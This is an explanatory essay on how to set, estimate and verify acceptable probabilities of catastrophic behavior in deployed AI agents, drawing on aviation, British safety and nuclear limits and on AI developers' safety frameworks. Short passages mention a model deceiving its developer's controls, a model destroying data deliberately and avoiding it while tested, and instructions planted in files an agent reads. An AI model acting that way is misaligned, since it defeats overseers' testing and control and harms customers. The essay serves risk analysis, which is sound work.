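# Acceptable probabilities of catastrophic behavior in deployed AI agents: how to set, estimate and verify them

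## What a claim about failure probability has to state

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Most of its mistakes are easy to repair, but some are not, and whoever releases an agent accepts some probability that it will one day do something catastrophic. An acceptable probability of catastrophic behavior is a limit on that probability, written down in advance, that the agent has to stay under. Aviation and nuclear power have used such limits for decades. The practice is new for AI agents, and it is still unclear whether anyone can measure the rare behavior of large models well enough for such a limit to be meaningful.

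Developers can't promise that the probability of catastrophic behavior is zero, because a language model normally produces text by drawing each word or piece of a word at random from a weighted list, and hardly anything on that list has a weight of exactly zero. A claim about failure probability therefore has to be about how small the probability is, and whether that is small enough for the number of times the agent will act.

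### Small probabilities, many tasks

Suppose an agent performs n tasks, fails on each with probability p, and the failures are independent of one another. It gets through all n without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np),

where the approximation holds for small p. A million tasks at one in a million give about 63%. A hundred thousand tasks at the same rate give 9.5%, and ten million make a failure all but certain.

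The product np is the expected number of failures, which is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, which works out to an average of one harmful output a day. If failures are independent, about 37% of days would have no harmful output and about 26% would have two or more. When np is well below one, the expected number and the probability are nearly equal, so confusing them matters little for real catastrophes. Whether failures are independent matters more. If a single bad update makes every task fail together, the same average p means far fewer days with failures, but many more failures on each of those days.

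Angell and colleagues also showed how much a single try can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama-3.1-8B on the single try, but its figure after 10,000 samples was about ten percentage points lower.

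These results call for some caution because another model judged which answers were harmful. By the formula above, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself push 63% of requests over the threshold. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the grader made fewer such errors, at least on Olmo's answers.

Much stronger models have a milder version of the same problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. They scored 100% when one success was enough, so their errors were mostly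 on questions they sometimes answered correctly.

Part of that drop is expected, because four independent tries with a 97% success rate all succeed only 89% of the time. But the average doesn't distinguish a model that always fails the same 3% of questions from one that has a 3% chance of failing any question. This difference matters to an operator, who can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails but will find it harder to plan around failures that could occur on any task.

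### The parts of a complete claim

Suppose a company runs an agent that administers other companies' cloud systems. The agent resizes servers, changes access rights and deletes unused storage, performing 10 million tasks a year. The catastrophic event is the irreversible destruction of a customer's production data, the live data that the customer's business runs on. The company decides to tolerate one such event in 100 years across all its customers combined.

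A limit of one event in 100 years is 0.01 events a year. For an agent that performs 10 million tasks a year, that is 0.01 / 10^7 = 10^-9, or one event per billion tasks. An agent running exactly at this limit has a 63% chance of at least one event in a century, about 9.5% in ten years and about 1% in any single year.

Suppose the company advertises its agent as "99.9999999% safe". The number matches the limit, but a customer learns almost nothing from it. A complete claim would be, for example, that over the 12 months after release, on the mix of tasks customers actually submit, the agent irreversibly destroys a customer's production data on fewer than one task in a billion, with 95% confidence. This claim specifies the event, unit of exposure, input distribution, period, rate and confidence, and it would be incomplete if any of them were missing.

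A claim about failure probability has to state which event counts as a failure. Otherwise, "fails on fewer than one task in a billion" could refer to mislabeling a server or wiping out a company, and nobody could count failures to check the claim.

The unit of exposure is whatever the rate is "per", such as an action, a task or a customer. If an average task takes 50 actions, then 10^-9 per action is 5 × 10^-8 per task, and the company should expect an event every two years. A rate per customer is even easier to misunderstand. For a company with 1,000 customers, "one event in 100 years for each customer" means ten events a year.

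The input distribution is the population of tasks and circumstances over which the rate holds. Write D(x) for the share of tasks that are of type x, and q(x) for the probability that the agent fails on a task of that type. The overall rate is then

p = Σ D(x) q(x).

Both the task that arrives and the response the model samples are random. Suppose one task in a million asks the agent to delete a test database whose name differs by one character from the live one, and the agent deletes the live one in one of every thousand such cases. Those cases alone contribute 10^-6 × 10^-3 = 10^-9, which uses up the whole limit. If a new customer with similarly named databases doubles the share of these tasks, the agent exceeds the limit even though it hasn't changed. The probability q(x) can also differ widely between tasks that look alike. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a request,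 not designed to trick the model, can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

*Humanity's First Exam* deliberately uses a different distribution of questions from everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. This makes the test good at finding weak spots, but its error rates of 2% to 4% don't estimate how often these models fail in everyday use. A test set of routine tasks would instead underestimate the agent's failure rate.

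A claim about failure probability has to state the period it covers, because both the amount of use and the agent itself change over time. If use grows tenfold to 100 million tasks a year, a per-task rate that meant one event per century now means one per decade. The developer also updates the model and customers connect new tools, so a failure rate measured in January may not apply to the agent later in the year.

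A claim that doesn't give a rate has to use words like "extremely unlikely", which one reader may take to mean one in a thousand and another one in a billion.

Confidence is the part of the claim that people most often leave out, and it may be the most important part for rare events. If the company runs 10,000 test tasks and sees no destruction of data, the observed rate is zero. But an agent with a true rate of 10^-5 would also pass that test about 90% of the time, and in use it would destroy a customer's data roughly 100 times a year. An honest report of the test would give a confidence bound, which is calculated by a procedure whose result would be above the true failure rate in a stated share of repeated tests, commonly 95%.

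### What counts as the event

Of the six parts the event looks easiest to fill in, and it probably causes the most disputes.

A claim about failure probability has to state whether it counts the agent's actions or the resulting harms. If the cloud agent deletes a production database and a backup restores it an hour later, the agent has taken a catastrophic action but no catastrophic harm has occurred. Catastrophic actions are more frequent than catastrophic harms, so they yield data sooner, and their rate depends on the agent alone. People care about the harms, but the rate of harm also depends on safeguards such as the backup. Either count is legitimate, provided the measurement and the limit use the same one.

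The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) proposed to governments in June counts both acts and harms as "critical safety incidents". The acts include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a model's use of deception against its developer's controls, and the harms include loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. This is sensible for a reporting duty, since regulators want to hear about near misses. It would not work as the definition of the event in a probability claim, because five incidents in a year might be five deceptions that caused no harm or five fatal accidents.

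A claim also has to distinguish accidents from deliberate acts. The cloud agent might destroy data because it confused two names, because an attacker planted an instruction in a file it read, or because deletion served a goal the model was pursuing. The customer's loss is the same in each case, but the probabilities vary in different ways. Confusions recur at a fairly steady rate as long as the tasks stay similar. An attacker looks for the input on which the agent is weakest and then reuses it, so an average over ordinary tasks doesn't measure the risk from attacks. A model that destroys data deliberately may avoid doing so while it is being tested. It seems better to define the event by its outcome and estimate the rate separately for each cause, because a definition that includes intent requires someone to establish what the model intended.

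The claim also has to state how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. Any threshold is a blunt way to compare one hospital losing everything with a thousand shops each losing a day's orders, as the laws on AI catastrophes show.

*California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for developers of the most capable models, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of several listed things. In California's *Labor Code section 1107*, which uses the same definition to protect employees who report dangers, the list includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also includes acting without meaningful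 human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime such as murder or assault if a human did it.

The threshold of 50 people is a convention. An earlier version of the California bill, which an Assembly committee analyzed, set it at more than 100. A bill in Illinois, SB 3261, sets it at "50 or more", according to Fortune (2026), so an incident with exactly 50 victims would count as a catastrophe there but not in California. Anthropic's framework gives no figure of its own. It uses the phrase "significant death, injury, or damage" and recommends in a footnote a definition in line with California's.

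The same figures appear in a draft federal bill that Anthropic based on the framework, which leaked in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's language on overriding state law.

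These texts define the event carefully but specify very little about the other five parts. They don't state how probable a harm must be before the risk is "material", and "imminent" suggests a period without giving its length. A judge ruling on a petition under Anthropic's draft would have to supply the missing probability, and two judges could reasonably read the same words and differ by a factor of a thousand.

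The cloud agent's worst failure might also fall outside the legal definition. Destroying one mid-sized company's data would rarely cost a billion dollars. Even if it did, an accidental deletion is not assault, or a cyberattack in the ordinary sense. A hundred separate incidents at $20 million each would total $2 billion but would not meet California's single-incident condition. The law targets a different class of disaster, so a company can't assume that the legal definition covers what its own customers fear.

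Two parties that disagree about which events count as failures cannot agree on how often failures occur, however good their statistics are. Unclear definitions can also affect what gets reported. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and suggests that this may be partly because the scope of the duty is legally uncertain.

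### Chance and ignorance

Even when a claim includes all six parts, a small probability can express two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the world, where the agent has a definite failure rate but nobody can predict which task it will fail on. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of that rate. More testing reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

The difference is easy to miss because a single number can combine both kinds. Suppose the cloud company's engineers are 99% sure that the agent's true rate is 10^-10 per task, but see a 1% chance that their tests missed a flaw that makes it 10^-7. The average is about 1.1 × 10^-9. An agent whose rate is known to be exactly 1.1 × 10^-9 would have the same chance of failure on the next task and the same expected number of events in the coming year, 0.011.

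The chance of two or more disasters in the first year of use is about 0.006% with the known rate and about 0.26% with the uncertain one. The latter is over forty times higher because a flawed agent would keep destroying data about once a year. From the company's point of view, failures in the uncertain case are not independent, since they all depend on whether the agent is flawed.

A first loss should also lead to different decisions for the two agents. For the agent with the known rate, it is very bad luck and no reason to revise the estimate. For the other agent, at least one loss in the first year raises the probability of the flaw from 1% to about 86%, and the company ought to withdraw that agent. A year of 10 million tasks without a loss is much weaker evidence, and lowers the probability of the flaw only from 1% to about 0.4%.

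So a company that adopts a limit of 10^-9 still has to decide what the limit applies to. The uncertain agent, with its average of 1.1 × 10^-9, fails if the limit applies to the average but passes if the engineers must be 99% sure that the true rate is below the limit.

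## How regulated industries set their limits

The cloud company's limit of 10^-9 per task is an assumption, and a customer could fairly ask why it isn't ten times stricter or looser. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works set their numbers in quite different ways, and they relied more on rough estimates than you would guess from the numbers.

### One in a billion flight hours

The best-known limit applies to large aircraft. Each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of about 10^-9 or less per flight hour. Such a condition is a failure, or combination of failures, that would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, describes the figure's British origins.

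In the 1960s the British officials who certified the Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of these accidents, and reasoned that accidents from this cause should stay below one per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check that total proved impractical. So the officials assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

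10^-6 × 0.1 / 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

The accident rate came from experience, the 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 was an assumption that made the calculation workable. If an aircraft had 500 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause severe accidents at half the rate of all severe accidents in the 1960s. Airliners also crash much less often now than they did then, so the same calculation with today's accident rate would give a stricter limit.

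The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the values since, reasoning that aircraft certified this way have proved acceptably safe in service. That record supports the method more strongly than it supports the specific values, because the method also includes design rules that provide much of the safety. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. The FAA also limits the probability that a hidden fault is already present when a second one occurs. In one of its worked examples, a pair of faults with a joint probability of 10^-9 is still unacceptable, because one of them could lie undetected with a probability of 0.4%, above the FAA's limit of 0.1%. The FAA adds that its values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated probability of 10^-9 isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

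The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European regulator also plans to apply 10^-9 to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. The federation repeats the assumption used to derive that number, 100 failure conditions "in a typical large aircraft", but an air taxi may have far fewer, or different ones.

The cloud agent's assumed limit is also 10^-9, but the two figures aren't comparable. The aviation figure covers one failure condition during one hour of flight, while the cloud company's covers every way of destroying a customer's data during one task, and its agent performs over a thousand tasks an hour.

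### The British band from 10^-4 to 10^-6

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), starts from the risk to each individual. Its 2001 report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and above 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear it in the wider interest of society. HSE calls a risk below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable" for both groups and usually requires no further action to reduce it. It justifies this lower threshold by comparison with the risk of dying from any cause, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. An extra risk of 1 in a million increases that by one part in 10,000.

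Between the two lines, an operator has a duty to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost in money, time and trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant, each with a 10^-5 chance a year of dying in an accident there, and a new valve would halve that chance for 20 years. The valve would prevent

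1,000 × (5 × 10^-6) × 20 = 0.1 deaths.

In 2001, HSE's benchmark was about £1 million per death prevented, which makes the valve worth £100,000. An operator would have to fit it at that price, and probably at £150,000 as well, because an operator can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At £10 million the operator could refuse. The law does not define where "gross" disproportion begins.

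Many operators never do this calculation. HSE expects them to follow established good practice whatever the risk estimate, and in most cases considers that sufficient. It admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers. Most of the pressure on operators seems to come from the expectation that they follow good practice and the duty to keep improving.

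Britain's nuclear regulator converts the lower line, a risk of 1 in a million a year, into a radiation dose. Under the standard model, each sievert of radiation adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer, and the risk is proportional to the dose even at tiny doses. The lower line therefore corresponds to 10^-6 / 0.05 = 2 × 10^-5 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year. The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures.

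The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by a government taskforce, uses this target as its main example of a limit that has gone wrong. The regulator lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had barely changed. Defenders of the targets say inspectors use them only to decide when to stop asking for further reductions. The taskforce answers that both operators and inspectors treat them as goals, so designers spend money on reductions with negligible benefit. This criticism seems fair, and it would apply to any published limit for AI agents. If regulators tighten a limit whenever the industry does better, they are no longer basing it on how much harm is acceptable.

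Both countries are now revising these rules. The UK government promised in March 2026 that an expert panel would define the tolerability terms for the nuclear sector by June, and that legislation would define gross disproportion. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that some of the clarifications on risk definitions were over 90 days late by the end of September. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed to drop its 50-year-old rule that operators keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), one radiation physicist says the rule was a fair idea but forced companies into ever stricter measures.

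American and French regulators also set limits on the reactor itself. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, give the US limits as 10^-4 per reactor-year for core damage and 10^-6 for a large release of radioactivity. The unit matters here as it does for the cloud agent, because 100 reactors exactly at the core-damage limit would have about one damaged core a century.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

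A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish a plant that might kill one neighbor from a plant that might kill all of them together. Analysts compare such plants with a frequency-fatality curve, or FN-curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N, usually on logarithmic axes. A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart and check whether a plant's curve stays below it.

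HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit for major industrial sites on the level of risk at the Canvey Island installations on the Thames. Parliament had discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

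The simplest way to extend one point into a line is to keep F × N constant. HSE's point gives (2 × 10^-4) × 50 = 0.01, so accidents killing 500 or more would have to stay below 1 in 50,000 a year. Along this line, accidents that kill 10 to 100 people contribute as many expected deaths as accidents that kill 100 to 1,000. A stricter rule keeps F × N² constant, so accidents with ten times as many deaths have to be a hundred times rarer. A Dutch guideline for industrial sites sets F × N² = 10^-3. At 50 deaths, its limit is 4 × 10^-7 a year, 500 times stricter than HSE's.

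It is reasonable to require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be more than ten times as rare. One accident with 500 deaths can overwhelm hospitals and wipe out a community in a way that 500 separate deaths do not, and it may make the public lose trust in an industry. Probability estimates are also least reliable for the largest accidents, because hardly any have happened, so part of the extra strictness may be a margin for error.

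The objection is that each victim loses the same thing whether they die alone or with others. A rule with N² can lead a regulator to prevent one death in a huge accident when the same money would have prevented several deaths in small ones. Even the simpler line can fail a plant with fewer expected deaths and pass one with more. Suppose one plant has only one possible accident, which kills exactly 50 people and has a frequency 5% above the limit. It fails, with about 0.01 expected deaths a year. A plant just under the line for every N from 1 to 1,000 passes, with about 0.075 expected deaths a year, seven times as many.

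HSE gives some weight to how many people an accident could kill at once, but does not treat it as decisive. *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance from HSE's solicitors that judgments of gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Yet HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risks, which matter only because of the total number of people exposed.

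The cloud company has to make a similar choice. Its limit is on the number of events, so an update that wipes out 200 customers' data in one night counts the same as the loss of a single customer's data.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts targets for the safety devices themselves into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It uses one scale for functions that run continuously or are needed often, and another for functions needed at most once a year.

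| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous or frequent use | Probability of failure per demand, rare use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |

The per-demand and per-hour scales match because a year has about 10^4 hours. If a plant needs a shutdown valve once a year and the valve fails on one demand in 10,000, the result is 10^-4 failures per year, or about 10^-8 per hour.

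The required level depends on how much the device has to reduce the risk. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once in ten years, and the tank would then burst and kill 50 people unless the valve opened. To stay within HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, the valve may fail at most (2 × 10^-4) / 0.1 = 0.002 of the times it is needed, which falls within SIL 2. In practice, engineers would aim for a lower failure rate, since HSE's limit is the highest risk it tolerates.

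The level required of the cloud agent depends on what counts as the device. One event in 100 years is about 1.1 × 10^-6 per hour. If the whole service is one device that runs around the clock, it only has to reach SIL 1, the least demanding level. If the company has 1,000 customers and each customer's agent counts as a separate device, the same limit is 1.1 × 10^-9 per agent-hour, which is SIL 4. Treating the agents as 1,000 separate devices would be misleading, though, because they would all run on the same model and a flaw in one would likely be in all of them.

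### What could justify a limit

This arithmetic divides a total risk among parts or converts one unit into another. It doesn't show that a given risk is acceptable, so the total has to be set some other way.

Regulators often base their limits on risks that people already accept. The classic statement of this approach is Chauncey Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr compared the deaths per hour of activities such as hunting, skiing and flying with the money people spent on them or earned from them. People appeared to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose than from activities imposed on them, and the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit. Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 1986 that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbors' existing risk of accidental death. Americans' risk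 of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit for the plant was about 5 in 10 million a year.

Starr assumes that people would still accept the risks they put up with if they knew about them and had a choice. But they may not know, or may have no alternative. When Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the participants thought that many existing risks were too high. A defender of Starr can answer that people can ask for more safety in a questionnaire without giving anything up, while their behavior shows what they will give up for it. That reply works fairly well for skiing, but it is much weaker for dangers that people don't know they face, as is often the case for customers of an AI agent.

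Averages can also hide what people object to. In the late 1990s, domestic gas posed a risk to the public of about 1 in 1.5 million a year, below HSE's "broadly acceptable" line. HSE still acted firmly, because some of the deaths happened when landlords skipped cheap safety checks. Comparing risks one at a time also ignores their total. A hundred new technologies could each carry a trivial risk of 1 in a million and together expose a person to a risk of 1 in 10,000, the level HSE regards as unacceptable.

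Cost-benefit analysis sets limits without relying on custom. A regulator tightens the limit until the next improvement would cost more than the harm it prevents. The usual reply to people who find it offensive to put a price on death is that the £1 million is what society spends to remove small risks from many people, and that refusing to name a figure doesn't remove the trade-off. I think deciding whose costs and benefits count is the more serious difficulty.

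The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* says that a single reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year, but regulators cannot weigh this benefit in individual safety decisions. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone reply in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. Delaying a reactor causes deaths if the alternative is gas, but may do little harm if it is wind power.

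A pure cost-benefit rule has no upper bound on individual risk either, so it would let a company expose a few people to almost any danger as long as enough others gained. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* notes that an activity's benefits may go to one group while its potential harms fall on another. A cap on each person's risk protects the second group however large the total benefit is. Fairness also helps explain why HSE's cap is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, who receive wages and can, in principle, leave.

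HSE acknowledges a common complaint about fairness-based caps on risk, that they push regulators toward worst-case scenarios and disproportionately expensive safety measures. Fairness is also hard to separate from cost. HSE advises against most significant new housing where the risk of death exceeds 10 in a million a year, although people in existing homes may face a higher risk. It treats the two differently because refusing planning permission is cheap compared with altering a plant that already has neighbors. HSE's framework combines fairness and cost by setting a cap based on fairness and mainly weighing costs below it. This seems sensible, but it means the limits don't follow from a single principle.

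### Two answers for the cloud agent

Suppose, in this invented example, that the cloud company has 1,000 customers, and that a customer with human administrators irreversibly loses its production data once in 1,000 years on average. Without the agent, there would be about one such loss a year across all customers. If the agent only has to match the people it replaces, the limit is one loss a year, or 10^-7 per task. If it may add only 0.1% to the existing risk, as in the American rule for nuclear plants, the limit is one loss in 1,000 years across all customers, or 10^-10 per task.

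For a cost-benefit calculation, suppose each loss costs $20 million and each tenfold cut in the agent's failure rate costs $500,000 a year in extra checks and slower work.

| Tenfold cut, in events per task | Yearly losses avoided | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-7 to 10^-8 | $18 million | $0.5 million |
| 10^-8 to 10^-9 | $1.8 million | $0.5 million |
| 10^-9 to 10^-10 | $0.18 million | $0.5 million |

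The company should make the first two cuts and stop at 10^-9. The British duty might require it to make the last cut too, because that cut costs only 2.8 times what it saves, and nobody has settled whether that ratio is grossly disproportionate.

The two methods give limits from 10^-7 to 10^-10, a factor of a thousand, and the comparison with existing risk produces both ends of that range. The assumed limit of 10^-9 falls within the range, but the range is too wide to single it out. Neither calculation includes people who never chose to use the agent, such as the patients of a hospital whose records it deletes. A fairness cap for them could be stricter than any limit the company would agree with its customers.

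To do the cost-benefit analysis, the company would also need to know what a tenfold cut in risk costs and be able to tell whether the cut had happened. Nobody has this information. An engineer can get a failure rate for a second valve from the record of similar valves, but no such record exists for a new instruction in an agent's prompt or another round of training.

### What AI agents lack

The officials who certified the Concorde could start from an accident record, but companies have used AI agents widely for only a short time, and their knowledge of failures is scattered and often private. In its advice on accident statistics, HSE warns that too small a sample can mislead, while a longer period may bring in accidents that developed differently from the one in question. The cloud company faces both problems, because last year's incidents may come from a model it no longer runs and this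 month's tasks are too few to reveal a rare failure.

This is partly because aircraft designs are stable. An aircraft type flies for decades, and the FAA expects at least an assessment of how any modification affects the existing safety analysis. If a manufacturer replaces one pump, most of that analysis still holds. Retraining a model can change any of its behavior, so the cloud company may have to treat each new version as a new design until it has evidence that the old results still apply.

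The division by 100 also relied on separable parts. Aircraft engineers list a system's functions, work out what happens when each one fails, and give each serious failure its own probability. They still have to check that the failures are independent, because a fire or a maintenance error can cause several at once. Independence is doubtful for the cloud agent. The same model reads the request, picks the database and decides whether to ask for confirmation, so one misunderstanding can cause errors in all three steps. Nobody can be confident that a list of the agent's catastrophic failure conditions is nearly complete.

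The cloud company has some advantages over the older industries. It can copy its agent, repeat a task in a simulated environment and log every command, whereas an aircraft maker can't fly the same flight 10,000 times under identical conditions. Running ten million tasks a year also quickly produces experience of failures that aren't extremely rare. The older industries, moreover, set their limits with imperfect records. Concorde was a new kind of aircraft, and its certifiers relied on a rough estimate and a convenient assumption. Other industries set rules only after disasters. Behrens and Özcan note that the US introduced safety guidelines for federal dams in 1978, after several major failures, including that of the Teton Dam in 1976.

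Aviation regulators also use other kinds of requirements where nobody can calculate a probability. The FAA exempts certain emergency-evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because evacuations vary too much for anyone to define suitable scenarios. It requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. A comparable rule for the cloud agent would be that no single command may permanently delete production data. The company could adopt this rule without knowing the agent's failure rate.

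## What AI developers and regulators have adopted

Developers of the most capable models also set rules that don't depend on a failure rate. Their safety policies describe abilities that would make a model dangerous and list the safeguards a model needs once it has those abilities.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk limit sets the highest acceptable likelihood of a given harm, such as 0.01 destroyed databases a year. A capability limit describes an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and a model with that ability needs stronger safeguards before release. AI companies call both "thresholds". Lawmakers also set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

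*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares limits based on computation, capabilities and risk. A developer can measure computation easily, even before training starts, but it is a poor guide to harm. Capabilities are a better guide, and the developer can test them itself. People ultimately care about risk, but it also depends on how many attackers there are and how well society can defend itself. Companies know their models and governments know more about the attackers, so neither can estimate the risk well alone. This difficulty largely explains why developers chose capability limits.

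Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company derive its capability limit from a risk limit. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, maps the ways a model could lead to harm, and looks for the level of capability at which the risk would become too high. Suppose it tolerates an increase of 0.1 percentage points a year in the chance of a biological attack and expects ten groups a year to attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most about 0.01 percentage points, and the company has to judge which test results correspond to that much help. If 100 groups a year would make the attempt instead of ten, the capability limit is ten times too loose.

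They give several reasons for having a risk limit. The limit concerns harm directly, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless. A company that commits to a limit before testing can't decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable, and it has less room to ignore the estimate. Using the same unit for every danger prevents a company from spending heavily on hacking risks while unknowingly tolerating ten times as much risk from weapons. The limit also doesn't prescribe safeguards, so developers are free to find better ones.

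The main argument against risk limits is that risk estimates are unreliable, since AI has a short record of incidents and nobody has a good understanding of why models fail. General-purpose models also have so many uses that somebody has to decide which harms a developer should answer for. Companies also have an incentive to underestimate risk, and people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues therefore conclude that risk limits should inform decisions without determining them. An estimate above the limit might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but it would not automatically block a release.

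This is a reasonable response to bad estimates, but it weakens one of their own arguments, because a company that is allowed to set aside an estimate as unreliable can again decide afterwards what risk it accepts.

The case for capability limits has also weakened since 2024, when Koessler and colleagues described capability tests as much less uncertain than risk estimates. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached one of its limits on automated AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. In November the evaluation organization METR disagreed with Anthropic about a related limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's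 early warning threshold.

Capability limits are also poorly suited to preventing accidents. The cloud agent can delete a production database because deleting storage is part of its job. Testing for this ability can't show whether the agent will misuse it once in a thousand tasks or once in a billion.

### What the current documents require

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Commitment 4, each signatory writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. All signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these, the criteria must be measurable tiers defined by model capabilities,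 and signatories may add risk estimates.

The Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but it accepts a word such as "moderate" as an estimate and sets no maximum probability. California's SB 53 also leaves developers to define their own thresholds.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI sets "High" and "Critical" capability levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* also relies on critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews whether its safeguards have made the risk manageable. Neither company states what probability of severe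 harm would be low enough.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has more numbers, but they also describe capabilities. A model reaches the limit for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if using AI for AI research plausibly doubles the rate of progress. Anthropic explains that doubling the rate would turn a ninefold yearly gain in effective computing power into an 81-fold gain.

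The policy is much less precise about harm. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their AI systems won't commit sabotage that irreversibly and "substantially" raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The policy doesn't define "substantially." "Catastrophic risk" here refers to harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, so the cloud agent could destroy every customer's data and still fall far short of this definition.

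### Absolute and marginal risk

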